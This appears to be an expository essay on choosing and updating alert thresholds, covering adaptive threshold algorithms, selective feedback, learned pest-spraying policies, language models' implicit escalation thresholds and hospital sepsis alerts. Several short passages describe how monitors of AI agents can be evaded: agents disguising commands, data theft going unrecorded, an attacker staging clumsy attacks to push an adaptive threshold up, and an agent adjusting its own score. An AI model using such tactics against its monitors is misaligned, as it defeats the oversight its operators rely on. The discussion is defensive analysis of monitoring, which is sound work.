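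Some differences, such as a different mix of harms, are easier to correct. Suppose half of the 200 known harms are leaked passwords and half are deleted files, but a new customer has three harmful deletions for every leak. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the developer can give each deletion three times the weight. If all nine misses were deletions, the weighted miss rate for the next deletion would be (27 + 3) / (100 + 300 + 3), or 7.4%. To get the rate back under 5%, the developer would have to lower the threshold until the system missed at most five deletions. This correction works only if the new customer's deletions look like the old ones.

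The method also extends to deliberate attempts to evade detection. The developer lists ways an attacker could alter each past case, and counts a case as missed if any altered version scores below the threshold. This is a useful precaution against an AI agent that might disguise its commands, but it covers only the disguises on the list.

### Updating the threshold continually

An algorithm can also adjust the threshold after every case, as in a method Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. In a simple version, with scores from 0 to 100 and a 5% limit on missed harmful cases, the algorithm lowers the threshold by 0.95 points after each miss and raises it by 0.05 points after each harmful case it catches. Nineteen catches cancel out one miss, so the threshold settles where the system misses one harmful case in 20.

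This rule doesn't require future cases to resemble past ones. If harms become harder to detect, misses accumulate and the threshold falls. If the threshold starts at 25, the average miss rate over 1,000 harmful cases can't exceed 5% by more than about 2.6 percentage points, whatever order the cases come in.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds only over the long run, so the system could miss many cases in a row just after conditions change. It also assumes somebody eventually discovers every miss. If an AI agent steals data and nobody notices, the algorithm doesn't record a miss, while each obvious attack it catches raises the threshold a little. An attacker who knew the rule could stage clumsy attacks to raise the threshold before attempting a serious one.

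Changes in the measurements can also look like changes in risk. Budak Akbal and Bayhan (2026) point out in *Beyond Algorithmic Accuracy*, a review of AI for insect control, that traps of different colours catch different mixes of insects. If a threshold adjusted automatically after a farmer switched from blue traps to yellow, it would be responding to the change of trap rather than a change in risk. Budak Akbal and Bayhan ask developers to track how accuracy changes between seasons and to decide in advance when to retrain. They also regard a test on future data, with the model and decision rules fixed beforehand, as stronger evidence than a test on past data. Developers cannot run such a test on a threshold that changes every day, but they can run it on the rule that updates the threshold.

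### When treatment hides the harm

Suppose a hospital's system raises 100 alerts and 40 of them are right, meaning the patient would come to harm without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 patients and prevent 24 of the 40 harms. The records then show 16 patients who came to harm and 84 who didn't. An algorithm that learns from these records will count only 16 alerts as correct and raise the threshold. If the treatment worked better, the algorithm would count even fewer alerts as correct.

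This is selective feedback, and more data of the same kind won't fix it. The hospital would record the same 16 harms if 40 alerts were right and treatment prevented 60% of the harm, if 20 were right and treatment prevented 20%, or if 80 were right and treatment prevented 80%. The algorithm can't distinguish these possibilities without an estimate of how well treatment works, and data from treated patients alone can't provide one.

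Retraining the model can make the problem worse. Patients just below the threshold get no alert, so all their harms appear in the records, while treatment prevents some of the harms above it. If 30% of the patients just below the threshold come to harm, they look almost twice as risky as the treated patients above it, and the retrained model may score the sickest patients lower than before. The problem is extreme when the system blocks an AI agent's commands, because a blocked command does no harm, so every block looks like a false alarm.

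#### Finding out what would have happened

The most direct remedy is to leave some cases untreated, which is routine in farming. *Unconventional Strategies for Aphid Management in Sorghum* describes a trial in which researchers left some plots without insecticide and sprayed others once aphids averaged 40 per leaf. In other plots, they sprayed individual plants that had aphids, as a robot might.

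Untreated cases that arise on their own are less reliable. *Landscape simplification increases vineyard pest outbreaks and insecticide use* reports that some winegrowers never sprayed, however bad the infestation. Their vineyards provide a comparison, but these growers may also choose hardier vines or sell to buyers who care less about damage.

In a hospital, withholding alerts from 100 similar patients would reveal the 40 harms, but doctors could have prevented 24 of them, which no ethics committee should accept. Randomising cases close to the threshold is easier to justify, because intervening and waiting cost about the same there. In the earlier example of a $30 review and a $3,000 harm, the threshold was 1.7%. Skipping 1,000 reviews at that risk level would save $30,000 and allow about ten extra harms, which would also cost about $30,000. However, the company would keep the savings even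 if other people suffered the harms.

Adding alerts at random just below the threshold is usually safer than removing them above it. The cases without an extra alert get the same treatment as before, so the experiment only takes extra staff time. Suppose harm occurs in 8 of 500 cases with an extra alert and in 20 of 500 without one. The true risk without an extra alert is then about 4%, and intervening prevents about 60% of the harm. But the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from roughly 10% to 80%, so even 1,000 cases give only a rough answer. For an AI agent, a developer can sometimes do better by running the blocked command in an isolated copy of the system to see what it would have done.

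Where experiments are impossible, researchers can try to estimate the effect of treatment from existing records. *Causality and Explainability for Trustworthy Integrated Pest Management* (Tsoumas, Sitokonstantinou et al., 2023) proposes comparing farmers who followed a system's advice with farmers who didn't, before and after the advice began. If losses fell from 10% to 6% among those who followed it and from 9% to 8% among the others, the estimated benefit would be three percentage points. This estimate is valid only if losses in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the advice. They might not have, because farmers who take advice may also be improving in other ways. The paper presents a plan without results.

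A fixed threshold also provides a way to measure what the intervention achieves. Cases that score just above and just below it have almost the same risk, but only those above get the intervention, so the size of any sudden drop in harm at the threshold measures the intervention's effect. This comparison fails if staff also watch the cases just below closely, or if an agent can adjust its own score.

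### Learned spraying policies

Pest control should be a good test of whether learned thresholds beat expert ones, because the expert thresholds are published. But Budak Akbal and Bayhan found that many studies of AI for pests stop at identifying or counting insects. They call economic thresholds the missing decision layer between counting insects and deciding whether to spray. They didn't search the literature systematically, so their review can't show how common this gap is, but its 153 references cover the field broadly.

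Some systems use an existing threshold without fitting it to data. *PestMA* (2025) tested language models on 68 British pest scenarios and marked a decision as correct if it matched that of an expert system, which compares the infestation with an established threshold. A model using a better threshold would therefore have been marked wrong whenever its decision differed from the expert system's.

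In *A data-driven, machine learning framework for optimal pest management in cotton*, Meisner, Rosenheim and Tagkopoulos (2016) come closest to learning a threshold from real farms. They collected 1,498 records of commercial cotton crops in California's San Joaquin Valley, each covering one field in one year. For each week of June and July, they estimated how a plant bug affected yield and how spraying changed the bug's numbers. They then worked backwards from the end of the season to find the most profitable decision at low, medium and high bug densities.

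The resulting policy recommended spraying only in the first two weeks of June. Growers had sprayed in only about 10% of the cases where the policy recommended spraying, and 46% of the records included at least one spray that the policy advised against. Meisner and colleagues conclude, with good reason, that a single threshold for the whole season is undesirable, but experts can also publish a different threshold for each week.

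The study also shows how selective feedback affects a learned policy. The recommendation to spray with the highest estimated value, $45.59 an acre, was for medium bug densities in Pima cotton, a high-priced species, in the first week of June. Growers had sprayed in only 2% of those cases, so there was little evidence of what spraying would do. No grower had let the bugs reach extreme densities, and Meisner and colleagues warn that spraying probably pays at those densities, even in weeks when their policy doesn't recommend it.

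They call the policy robust because it gave the same advice for 87% of the combinations of week and density when they removed a third of the data. However, the full policy recommends spraying in only five of 42 combinations across the two cotton species. A policy of never spraying would agree with it in 88% of the combinations, so this test can't show that the recommendations to spray are stable. The density at which spraying starts is also partly arbitrary. "Medium" began at 0.66 bugs per sample because that divided the data into three groups of similar size.

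*AgGym* (Khosravi, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator instead of farm records. The simulator divides a field into small plots, each healthy, infected or beyond saving, and infection spreads between neighbouring plots. A learning algorithm chose when to spray the infected plots and which of three chemical strengths to use. Its penalty was the money lost to crop damage and spent on chemicals, and it trained over 10,000 simulated seasons.

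Khosravi and colleagues compared the learned policy with records from seven Iowa farms where the whole field had been sprayed.

| | Real fields, all sprayed | Learned policy in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of field sprayed | 100% | 3.7% to 14.9% |
| Chemical cost per acre | $1.23 to $2.44 | $0.17 to $0.62 |
| Yield loss | 5% to 18% | 0% on every farm |

Much of this difference may come from the simulated conditions rather than from learning. The simulated policy had complete information about infections and could spray each plot accurately, while the real farmers had neither advantage. Under those conditions, a simple rule to spray each plot as soon as an infection appears might have done equally well. The simulator was also only moderately accurate for untreated fields, explaining 58% of the variation in yield loss. *AI driven multi modal deep learning system for wheat disease detection*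 notes that many farming studies of this kind rely on hand-made simulators or perfect information.

The reward also covers only one season and leaves out resistance to the chemicals. Hackett and Bonsall (2019), in *Insect pest control, approximate dynamic programming*, warn that algorithms that plan over a shortened period may miss the best action when short-term costs conflict with long-term benefits.

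None of these studies compares a learned policy with an established economic threshold, and apparently no published field trial does either. The sorghum trial had untreated plots next to plots managed by a threshold, but its robot-style spraying followed a fixed rule. Adding plots managed by a learned policy would provide the missing test. *AgGym* is evidence that precise spraying could save chemicals, but it doesn't show whether an algorithm chooses thresholds better than entomologists do.

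### The best case for learning

Fitting a threshold to data is most useful where no published threshold applies. *Identifying the natural enemy-adjusted economic threshold (NEET) for dynamically optimal pest management* (Bi, 2023) discusses high tunnels, plastic-covered structures in which growers raise crops such as spinach outside the normal season. Dense planting and warmth often make pests worse there than in open fields, while the walls help keep predatory insects inside. Thresholds from open fields don't apply in high tunnels, and Bi knew of no research that gave growers one adjusted for those predators.

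Bi's answer is a mathematical model of aphids and their predators. An algorithm could instead start from the open-field threshold and adjust it as growers report their results. Suppose the open-field threshold is 40 aphids per plant, local records support 20, and the algorithm gives the open-field threshold the same weight as 50 local crops. The algorithm would set the threshold at 30 after 50 crops and 25 after 150. A few odd results could not change it much, and growers wouldn't have to wait years for a trial.

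Records from hundreds of ordinary fields can also reveal yield losses of 1% or 2%, which Meisner and colleagues consider too small for most trials to detect. However, only an experiment can rule out other causes for those losses.

The same argument applies to alerts. The best sepsis threshold differs so much between hospitals that each has good reason to fit its own. A monitor on AI coding agents may check thousands of commands a day at a company whose software is unlike anything in the developer's tests. If staff can quickly establish whether each flagged command was harmful, and mistakes are easy to undo, an algorithm could find a suitable threshold within weeks. But a company that suffers one serious data theft a year would need 19 years to collect enough cases to fit a threshold with a 5% limit on misses.

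## When the threshold lies inside a language model's judgement

A language model's implicit threshold is the level of confidence at which it switches from escalating to acting alone. Unlike a learned threshold, which is a number someone can look up, it may not be written down anywhere in the system, in which case people can find it only by testing the model.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured such a threshold in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They had it answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and calculated its confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options. Then they asked the same questions again and added an option to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of them, and was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. The shift from declining to answering was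 gradual, and by the fitted curve the model still declined about a quarter of questions at 97% confidence. The prompt had warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe, so the 77% reflects that wording as well as the model.

Confidence also seems to cause these decisions. In a second model, Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity that tracks confidence. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions when they pushed confidence down as far as the experiment allowed, and 7% when they pushed it up.

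### The rule for acting or escalating

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the threshold a model ought to use. Let c be the cost of escalating, mainly a person's time, w the cost of an error, and p the chance that the model's decision is right. Acting costs nothing if the decision is right, so on average it costs (1 − p) × w. The model should escalate when that is more than c:

c < (1 − p) × w

p < 1 − c / w

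If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%. With a 70% chance of being right, acting costs 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 times as much as escalating, so the model should escalate. This is the expected-loss rule applied to the chance of being right instead of the chance of harm, so here a higher threshold means more escalation. (The paper's introduction has the direction the wrong way round in one place, but its definitions and results all work this way.)

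The rule assumes that the person who takes over never makes a mistake. Shaikh (2026) drops this assumption in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, where a small model hands tasks to a larger one. If whoever takes over is right with probability q, the expected loss from escalating is c + (1 − q) × w, and the threshold becomes q − c / w. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%.

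As with any expected-loss threshold, the estimate of p also has to be calibrated. If a model overestimates p by 10 points and applies a 75% threshold, it will act whenever the true p is above 65%.

### Thresholds nobody chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, two from each of four families, on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The researchers reported a fifth task, on moral dilemmas, separately.

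A model's confidence is hard to observe, so as a substitute the researchers stated in each prompt how well a simple rule had predicted similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different levels of stated accuracy. They defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which that line crosses 50%.

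Based on the rule above, the last column of the table shows how many times worse an error would have to be than an escalation to justify each threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 escalations |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 escalations |
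| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite value |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 escalations |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no finite value |

A model's size doesn't predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model has a threshold 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. A company that upgraded from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would, without changing any settings, go from treating an error as 11 times as bad as an escalation to treating it as about twice as bad.

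A threshold can come out above 100% when the fitted line is extended. Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases when the stated accuracy is 60%, and 62% of cases when it is 95%. The line falls by 0.8 points for each point of accuracy, so it would reach 50% at an accuracy of 110%. Such a model escalates often, and its escalation rate changes little with accuracy, but you can't tell this from the threshold alone. On the moral dilemmas, the models escalated 68% to 100% of cases and the stated accuracy made little difference, so a threshold measured on one task may not apply to another.

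To measure the models' confidence in their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt. If a model escalated 40% of cases both without the figure and when the prompt stated an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The method assumes that removing the figure doesn't change the threshold, so the exact percentage is less certain than the general pattern.

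Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one group of loan applications and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. Overconfident models don't always have a low threshold. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident and still escalated most cases, so a developer has to measure both confidence and the threshold.

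### Telling the model what an error costs

The obvious remedy is to tell the model the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as an escalation. They tested both models with and without extra reasoning before the answer. They counted escalating as correct when accuracy for that kind of case was below 75%, and acting as correct when it was above.

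| Correct decisions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much without the other. Even in the best result, about one decision in eight was wrong, although the prompt contained both the accuracy and the cost ratio.

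Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, did better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The examples covered three of the four tasks and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model decided correctly every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. The 11 included every combination for the film task, which was not in the training examples.

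When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, correct decisions fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. The model's arithmetic was still right, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% makes the model look better than it was, because the test's six cost ratios correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%, and a guess of 80% leads to the same decision at most of them, whatever the case. At the 4 to 1 ratio, where the threshold is 75% and the guess matters most, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

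Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right. If a company already has a reliable accuracy figure, one line of code will compare it with a threshold without mistakes, so the company doesn't need a language model for that.

Small models are especially unreliable at this comparison. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six models with up to 12 billion parameters the costs of both types of error and asked for a probability and a decision in the same answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just given. Fine-tuning reduced these contradictions, but the improvement carried over better to new subjects than to new ways of describing the costs.

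In the same experiment, the researchers also replaced one or both costs in the prompt with an irrelevant detail and asked the models what, if anything, was missing. Without reasoning or training, the models answered correctly in only 11% to 43% of cases. A developer who forgets to state a cost therefore can't count on a small model to point it out. After fine-tuning for this task, five of the six models were right at least 93% of the time.

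### Sixteen questions about one case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured thresholds without supplying an accuracy figure. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They sent 16 separate prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. In one, they asked for a decision without giving a threshold, and in the other 12 they asked for a decision under a stated rule.

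Those 12 prompts expressed four thresholds in three ways each. For a threshold of 20%, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. Another said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that won four points if the patient was sick and lost one otherwise, which breaks even at 20% because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. A model that follows instructions should switch its decision at the same probability in all three.

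Smolin and Wilder then looked for one number per case, between 0 and 1, that best accounted for all the model's answers. They call this number the model's belief, and they tied its scale to the probabilities the model reported. For each decision prompt they fitted a curve:

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of the belief

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is zero at 50%. The model is therefore equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of its belief equals −a / b. If a is 3 and b is 2, that is −1.5, or a threshold of 18%. The larger b is, the more sharply the behaviour switches. With these values, the model would screen about 79% of the time at a belief of 30% and 20% of the time at a belief of 10%.

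A single number per case, representing the model's belief, predicted the strongest models' answers well. When the researchers inferred this belief from one set of answers and used it to predict the others, it ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the three models whose fitted thresholds they plotted, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three wordings. Weaker models acted at different thresholds depending on the wording, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet.

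The likely reason is that following a cost instruction takes several steps. The model has to estimate the probability, turn "four times as bad" into 20%, and compare the two. In the strongest models, a single reported probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined, so their estimates and decisions seem to rest on the same quantity. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, but not in a form that works as a probability. Such a model can rank patients sensibly and still fail to judge whether a patient's risk is above a stated 20%.

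A model can be consistent in this way and still be inaccurate. If it estimates a 2% risk for patients whose real risk is 10%, it would apply a 5% threshold perfectly to its own estimates and leave all of those patients unscreened.

### What the two studies support together

The two studies share no models and asked different questions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether a model acts on its own prediction, while Smolin and Wilder tested whether it acts on the chance of an outside event. Their results are compatible, because the large unexplained differences appeared when no costs were stated and the close agreement appeared when they were. Smolin and Wilder also asked for reasoning first in every decision prompt, and stated costs worked best under that condition in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study.

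Together, the two papers support stating the costs or the threshold in the prompt, letting the model reason, and testing the result. They give no reason to trust a strong model's threshold when the prompt omits the costs. Both used single yes-or-no decisions, so neither shows how an agent's threshold might change over hours of work.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without stated costs. It used 1,248 versions of written patient cases and compared each model's probabilities with its advice on whether to go to an emergency department. Without stated costs, the implied cost of a missed emergency varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. When the prompt included a cost ratio, GPT-5.4 followed it closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5, though highly capable, moved in the right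 direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1.

The same study re-examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test while wrongly referring about 10% of other patients. The model reportedly behind it, GPT-5-mini, was good at ranking patients by risk. Telling that model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, without increasing needless referrals. If a misplaced threshold had been the only problem, catching more emergencies should also have led to some extra needless referrals. The instruction therefore probably made the model's decisions more consistent as well as shifting its threshold. The comparison included only 64 emergencies, and the researchers could not reproduce the service's exact configuration.

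### Keeping the estimate separate from the threshold

Shaikh keeps the threshold explicit by separating it from the estimate it applies to. While a small model writes its answer, a much simpler model uses the small model's uncertainty at each word to estimate how likely the finished answer is to be correct. When that estimate falls below the threshold, a larger model takes over. If prices change, the developer can recalculate the threshold without retraining either the models or the estimator.

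In a test on 257 programming tasks, the small model alone solved 62% and the large one 81%. The combination solved 75%, handed 37% of the tasks to the large model, and generated about as much text as the small model alone. That comparison counts words from both models equally, although the large model's words cost more to generate, so the real saving is smaller. Shaikh also proves that the extra loss from bad handovers depends on the error in the estimate, and concludes that developers should improve the estimate before refining the threshold. The worst errors are wrong answers that show no sign of uncertainty, because no threshold on that signal will catch them.

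### Language models and published pest thresholds

Pest control offers a simpler test because the right threshold is often already published. In *PestMA*, one language-model agent drafts advice for a farmer, a second searches for missing information and a third checks the result. The prompts left out the action threshold, so the agents had to find it themselves. The first two agents matched the expert system's decision in 59 of 68 cases (86.8%), and adding the checker raised this to 63 (92.6%). These figures don't show whether the five remaining errors were needless treatments or missed outbreaks.

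In one of the published examples, an implicit threshold replaced a written one. A sugar beet field had 800 nematodes per litre of soil, and the first agents advised the farmer to consider treatment. The checker found official guidance that severe symptoms can occur above 1,000, but still supported early action because 800 was close. Under *PestMA*'s rule for a correct decision, a count below the threshold means no immediate treatment.

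Acting at 800 may be reasonable if damage begins at 1,000, since an economic threshold is supposed to be lower than the injury level. But an agronomist should make that judgement once and publish it. If an agent makes it separately for each field, two farmers with the same count may get different advice. It would be safer to have the agents look up the published threshold and ordinary code compare it with the count.

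### Measuring a model's implicit threshold

A model's threshold has to be tested, even if the model can be asked what it is. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out the costs implied by four models' medical diagnoses, including the cost of deferring to someone else. All four models struggled to describe those costs accurately. The following procedure combines the methods of these studies and needs no access to the model's internal workings.

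1. Before testing, write down what an escalation and an error cost, the threshold that follows, and how far from it the model may be.
2. Collect several hundred past cases with known outcomes from the work the model will do. Include many that are hard to call, because easy cases reveal little about where the behaviour switches.
3. Ask the model for its decision on each case and the probability that this decision is right, without mentioning escalation or costs. Repeat this about five times and average the probabilities for the most common decision.
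4. In a new conversation, give the model the same case and that decision, and ask whether to act or escalate. Use the exact prompt, tools and reasoning level planned for real use, and repeat this too.
5. Fit a curve to the escalation rate at each level of reported confidence. Record where it crosses 50%, how steep it is there, and the margin of error.
6. Check how often the model was actually right at that level of confidence. This gives the real threshold.
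7. Repeat the test with the costs stated, in at least three equivalent wordings and at two or three other cost ratios. The threshold should stay put when only the wording changes and move when the costs do.

Suppose an interruption costs a software company $10 and a wrong action by its coding agent costs $200, so the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. In the test, the agent starts acting alone at a reported confidence of 90%, but it is right only 84% of the time when it reports 90%. Its real threshold is therefore 84%, where acting alone has an expected loss of $32, compared with $10 for an interruption. The company can state the costs in the prompt and test again. If that doesn't work, it can have the agent report only a probability and use code to escalate every case below a cutoff, set at the reported probability where the agent is right 95% of the time.

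Estimating a high threshold precisely takes many cases. With 100 cases close to the switch, if the observed escalation rate is 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If the rate falls by four points for each additional point of confidence, the threshold is uncertain by 2.5 points either way. For a threshold around 75%, this hardly matters, because the implied cost ratio stays between about 3.6 and 4.4. For one around 95%, the ratio could be anywhere from 13 to 40.

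The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model version, the reasoning level, the prompt or the tools. Even rewording the prompt can change the result. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma the instructions they had written for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of questions at every instructed threshold below 80%, and they had to find a paraphrase that worked.

Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes a change easier to see. If the old version escalated 60 of 300 cases and the new one escalates 36, staff need to read only the cases where the two differ. They should also add recent cases each time, since the agent's work may have changed too. If the new threshold is outside the range set in step 1, the old version should stay in use until someone has corrected the new one or approved the difference.

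## Leaving the choice to the hospital or the user

Epic lets each health system choose the threshold for its sepsis alerts. The expected-loss rule, C / (K × L), helps explain why this might work better than one threshold for everyone. C, the burden of responding, is lower on a ward with a spare nurse at night, and K, the share of the harm L that a response prevents, is lower where doctors already spot most cases themselves. Epic's score also isn't a calibrated probability, so even hospitals with the same values of C, K and L may need different thresholds.

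### One sepsis model in four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its discrimination, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5. The table compares the sites at the thresholds at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases, though the hospitals may have used different thresholds in practice.

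| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 encounters | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
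| Alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before doctors first act | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

(The number of patients flagged can be calculated from the other rows.) Catching 60% of cases means nearly seven false alarms for each correct alert at Michigan, but fewer than three in Oregon. A central rule requiring every hospital to catch 60% would therefore demand far more of Michigan's nurses. A central threshold of 25 would catch less than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites.

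Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works best on infections patients already have when they arrive. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The last row of the table matters for K because an alert that comes seven hours before doctors order the first test or antibiotic can change more than one that comes 84 minutes before, provided that someone acts on it.

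No threshold can help with some cases. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, which was the situation in 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites. A hospital with many such patients would gain more from faster blood tests than from a lower threshold, and its own staff are most likely to notice this.

Hospitals also decide how long to silence repeat alerts for the same patient. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, silencing them for eight hours cut alerts substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule lowered hour-by-hour discrimination from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think an early false alarm often silences the alert that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital should therefore test its threshold and its silencing rule together.

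Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients. A hospital that accepts the supplier's default threshold without such a check in practice uses a centrally set threshold, even though it is free to choose another.

### Choosing from a table of consequences

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto has a more deliberate procedure. Its PREDICT programme builds prediction models from patient records, and the doctors and nurses who will receive each model's alerts choose its threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme's data scientists show these clinicians the likely results at several thresholds. The table gives a hypothetical example with 930 patients over ten months, 205 of whom have the outcome the model predicts.

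| Threshold | Alerts per month | Alerts that are correct | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | 7 | 54% | 19% |
| 19.2% | 49 | 31% | 75% |
| 18.2% | 52 | 31% | 79% |

Suppose the model predicts which patients are likely to die, and an alert recommends a consultation with a palliative care specialist. If specialists are scarce, the team might choose seven alerts a month and accept missing most cases. If the patient's usual doctors check each alert before calling a specialist, the team might choose 49 a month. Those checks save the specialists' time but add to the doctors' work.

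Clinicians can understand this table without knowing any statistics, and it prompts them to think about who will do the work. But it leaves out how many false alarms are added for each extra case caught. Lowering the threshold from 58.6% to 19.2% catches 115 more cases over the ten months and adds 307 false alarms, or about 2.7 for each extra case. A team that considers a miss more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the lower threshold. Lowering it further to 18.2% adds only 2.3 false alarms for each extra case, so the same team should prefer 18.2%. A column with these figures would let the team compare each step with its own view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

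Whoever decides which thresholds to list also influences the choice. Two of these three options are nearly identical, and none falls between 7 and 49 alerts a month. A team that could handle 20 would have to choose too few or too many. The data scientists could avoid this by spacing the listed thresholds evenly by number of alerts.

After the team chooses, the model runs silently on current patients until the team is satisfied with its results. Once it is live, software checks every night whether the incoming data or predictions have shifted over the past month. The clinicians can also decide how far the share of cases caught, or the share of alerts that are correct, may fall before the model needs adjusting.

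### Starting from what staff can handle

Another way to choose a threshold is to decide how many alerts staff can answer and find the one that produces that number. Jang, Choi and colleagues tried this at a 708-bed hospital in South Korea in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2026). The model, VC-MAES, scores ward patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours. The study covered 48,790 admissions, including 706 with one of these events.

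Jang and colleagues used earlier research to set a manageable workload of 3 to 10 alerts per 100 patient-days, counting at most one alert per patient per day. Thresholds from 23 to 39 kept alerts within this range. Of these, they chose 29, the lowest threshold that flagged fewer than 5% of the scores not followed by an event. The table compares it with the thresholds from two standard formulas.

| Method | Threshold | Alerts per 100 patient-days | Scores before an event that reach the threshold | Average warning |
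|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 19.2 | 78% | 255 minutes |
| Workload limit | 29 | 6.4 | 59% | 219 minutes |
| F1 | 60 | 0.7 | 19% | 147 minutes |

On a ward with 30 patients, these thresholds would produce about six alerts a day, two a day, or one every five days. Jang and colleagues describe the drawback of the workload limit as a delay of about 30 minutes compared with the statistical optimum (the averages differ by 36 minutes). The share of scores before an event that reach the threshold also falls from 78% to 59%, so staff will probably miss some patients altogether, which is worse than a late warning.

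The evidence for this particular limit is thin. The range of 3 to 10 came from other hospitals, and the study didn't measure how many alerts this hospital's nurses could answer or whether patients did better. Several of the researchers also work for AITRICS, the company that makes the model.

A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee a fixed workload either. When Jang and colleagues limited their analysis to times when they could also calculate two older warning scores, the same threshold of 29 produced 9.7 alerts per 100 patient-days instead of 6.4. The patients in this subset were probably sicker, since staff measure sicker patients more often. A hospital that wants a steady workload has to keep counting alerts after setting the threshold.

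A hospital can also set limits on both workload and misses, though the model may not be good enough to meet both. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that wanted to catch 80% of sepsis cases with no more than 15 false alarms a day. In a test on 93,733 visits, the alert caught 76.4% of sepsis cases and flagged 4.7% of the other patients, or about ten false alarms a day. The developers could have lowered the threshold a little and still met the limit on false alarms.

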